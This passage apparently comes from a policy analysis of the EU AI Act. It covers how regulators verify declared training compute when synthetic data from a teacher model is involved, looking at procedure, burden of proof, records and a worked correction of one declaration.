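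If the corrected figure passes $10^{25}$ FLOP, the European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. If the developer doesn't, the Commission can still designate the model. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* gives the Act's reasoning, which covers both models whose status was unknown and models that a developer failed to report. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new evidence.

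An error in the compute total is very unlikely to lead to a model's recall. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of recalls in September 2026 when asked about incidents with OpenAI's agents, and that he reserved them for "extreme cases".

### How sure the Commission has to be

The Act does not give a standard of proof as a percentage, and the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on a fine under it. But different steps require different amounts of evidence. A request for information needs only a reason to check compliance, and a 53 per cent chance of an undeclared teacher is more than enough. An inconsistency between two documents is also more than enough, even without a test.

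Designation should require evidence about the figure itself, meaning tokens or chip-hours. A fine requires further evidence, because the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. In competition cases, where the Commission also fines companies, the Court gives the accused company the benefit of any remaining doubt. It would probably do the same here, so a 67 per cent chance is unlikely to be enough for a fine.

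A developer could also accept all the facts but dispute the rule. The guidelines aren't binding, "publicly accessible" has no definition, and the study for the Commission's research centre argued for excluding most stored synthetic data. It would be hard to call a developer negligent for taking a reasonable view of an undefined term. An auditor should therefore list the tokens, the teacher's size and the access status separately from the total, so that anyone can recalculate it if the Court reads the Act differently.

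Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. Three weeks is a short time for the developer to repeat a distillation test with its own control models, but it can ask for an extension. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

The right to reply includes access to the evidence. The developer receives the documents behind the findings with trade secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, on condition that they don't pass it on. If the teacher's provider volunteers its logs, a rival's outside experts may therefore read them. They could also see a watermark key if the Commission put it on the file, although in exceptional circumstances the Commission can withhold a document if disclosure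 would do more harm than good. The blind test described earlier, in which the provider keeps its key and returns only totals, would avoid part of this problem, but the developer's experts would then have good grounds to demand a repeat of the test with their own controls.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct was continuous, from the day it stopped. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court. If a developer deletes its generation records after a year, they could be missing for most of the period in which they might be needed.

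### Developers outside the EU

The Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, and a developer based elsewhere normally has to appoint a representative in the EU. The representative can receive an Article 91 request and has to answer it if the developer doesn't. Mätzler, whose firm acts as a representative, says that the AI Office assumed developers had already appointed one when it sent its first requests in August 2026.

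However, a representative in Dublin can't hand over cluster logs that a company in Hangzhou or San Francisco won't release. The Commission could fine the company for failing to answer, up to a maximum based on its worldwide turnover, but the fine is harder to collect if the company has few assets in Europe. Restricting the model's sale is a stronger threat against a paid service than against downloadable weights, which people can keep and copy.

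The open-source exemption creates a further gap for open-weight models, because it removes both the duty to keep a technical file and the duty to appoint a representative. If a foreign developer wrongly claims the exemption by leaving out generation compute, the Commission has no file to request and nobody in the EU to ask. Tests on the model are most useful here, since anyone can run them on the weights without permission, and a strong result may be the only ground for opening a case.

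### When the developer has no records

A developer may answer truthfully that it never counted the discarded samples, and fines for incomplete information don't obviously apply to information that never existed. This is unfair to careful developers. In the earlier example, a developer with full records reports $1.47 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and takes on the duties for systemic risk. A developer that deleted its logs can show only the tokens it kept, so it reports $5.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and avoids those duties.

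Tax authorities have long dealt with this problem. Under Britain's Value Added Tax Act 1994, if a trader hasn't kept the required records, the authority may assess the tax "to the best of their judgment". Germany's tax code tells officials to estimate when a taxpayer can't produce the books. EU customs officers who have reasonable doubts about a declared price ask the importer for more evidence, and may reject the price if the doubts remain. They then try other valuation methods in a fixed order, starting with the price of identical goods.

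An American tax case from 1930 addresses whether such estimates are fair. George M. Cohan, a Broadway performer, had kept no record of his travel and entertainment costs, and the tax board refused any deduction for many of them. An appeals court told the board to make the best estimate it could, and said it could lean against Cohan because he had caused the uncertainty. Congress later required proper records for such expenses.

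The AI Act contains no comparable presumption about compute. The closest provision in the implementing regulation lets the European Commission treat a document as non-confidential if its owner doesn't mark the secrets in it and justify their confidentiality. The Commission is more lenient about older models. Developers who released a model before 2 August 2025 don't have to retrieve information about training data if that would be a disproportionate burden, provided they say so and explain why in the copyright policy and public summary.

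The main objection to a presumption is that AI developers, unlike traders dealing with a tax office, haven't known in advance which records they would need. No binding rule has required them to count discarded tokens, and the guidelines only call for them to document their assumptions and uncertainties. A presumption would also be hardest on small developers, who have fewer staff to keep records, and on developers who bought a dataset from a seller that won't disclose its rejection rate. A fixed multiplier would also often be badly wrong. Developers may keep everything a teacher model produces or only one sample in a hundred, so assuming one in ten would overestimate the number of generated tokens by a factor of ten in some cases and underestimate it by as much in others.

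These are good reasons to limit a presumption, but not to reject one. The Commission could first publish the fields it expects in a generation record, then apply the presumption only to runs that start after that date. It could follow the customs method and estimate the figure from the nearest comparable evidence, such as the developer's unexplained chip-hours, or its rejection rate in a similar run for which records survive. The developer could rebut the estimate with any reliable evidence, including job logs or dated messages between engineers. The estimate should affect only the model's legal classification, since using it to prove negligence would punish the developer twice for the same missing record. This would probably require amending the Act or adopting a new implementing rule, because guidelines can't shift the burden of proof in court.

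### Correcting one declaration

Suppose now that the developer of the hypothetical student with 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens kept poor records. It declares $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is $6ND$ for the student's own training, and answers "Yes" on synthetic data. A probability test points to the developer's large internal model, which has 400 billion active parameters. The figure does not change, because the test does not show how much synthetic data that model generated, but the Commission now has two reasons to send a request.

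The developer's data inventory shows that 3 trillion of the training tokens came from that teacher and were never public. Generating them at $2N$ FLOP per token adds at least $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The developer deleted the rejected samples and has no count of them, but its job scheduler recorded 8 million H100-hours of work under the teacher's name. If the chips ran at between 20 and 40 per cent of their peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the work took between $5.7 \times 10^{24}$ and $1.14 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The total could now be on either side of the threshold.

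The developer replies with two documents. One is a memo from the time, which shows that 1.5 million of the chip-hours went into a failed experiment whose entire output it threw away. The other is a set of speed measurements from the remaining jobs, which put utilisation between 25 and 30 per cent. For the 6.5 million hours that count, the generation compute is between

$$(6.5 \times 10^{6}) \times 3{,}600 \times (989 \times 10^{12}) \times 0.25 \approx 5.8 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

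and, at 30 per cent, $6.9 \times 10^{24}$.

| Evidence so far | Generation compute | Cumulative training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 0 | $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Probability test | Unknown | $2.7 \times 10^{24}$, in doubt |
| Inventory of kept tokens | At least $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ | At least $5.1 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Scheduler history | $5.7 \times 10^{24}$ to $1.14 \times 10^{25}$ | $8.4 \times 10^{24}$ to $1.41 \times 10^{25}$ |
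| Developer's reply | $5.8$ to $6.9 \times 10^{24}$ | $8.5$ to $9.6 \times 10^{24}$ |

The auditor can check the last row against the inventory. At $8 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per token, the teacher generated between 7.2 and 8.7 trillion tokens, so the developer kept between 35 and 41 per cent of them. That share is consistent with a filter that picks the best of two or three answers. If the filter code picks the best of ten, the developer would have kept only about 10 per cent, and some of the generated tokens are still unaccounted for.

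The corrected declaration would be about $9.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, reported with the range and its assumptions. That is more than three times the original figure and far outside the 30 per cent margin, so the developer needs to correct its file. It does not need to make a systemic-risk notification, because the figure is still below $10^{25}$. Without the memo and the speed measurements, the range would still have spanned the threshold. A regulator with a presumption could then have used the top of the range, $1.41 \times 10^{25}$, while one without would have had to keep asking for evidence. If the developer trains the model further on private text from the same teacher, generating another 1.1 trillion tokens, kept or discarded, would bring the total to the threshold.
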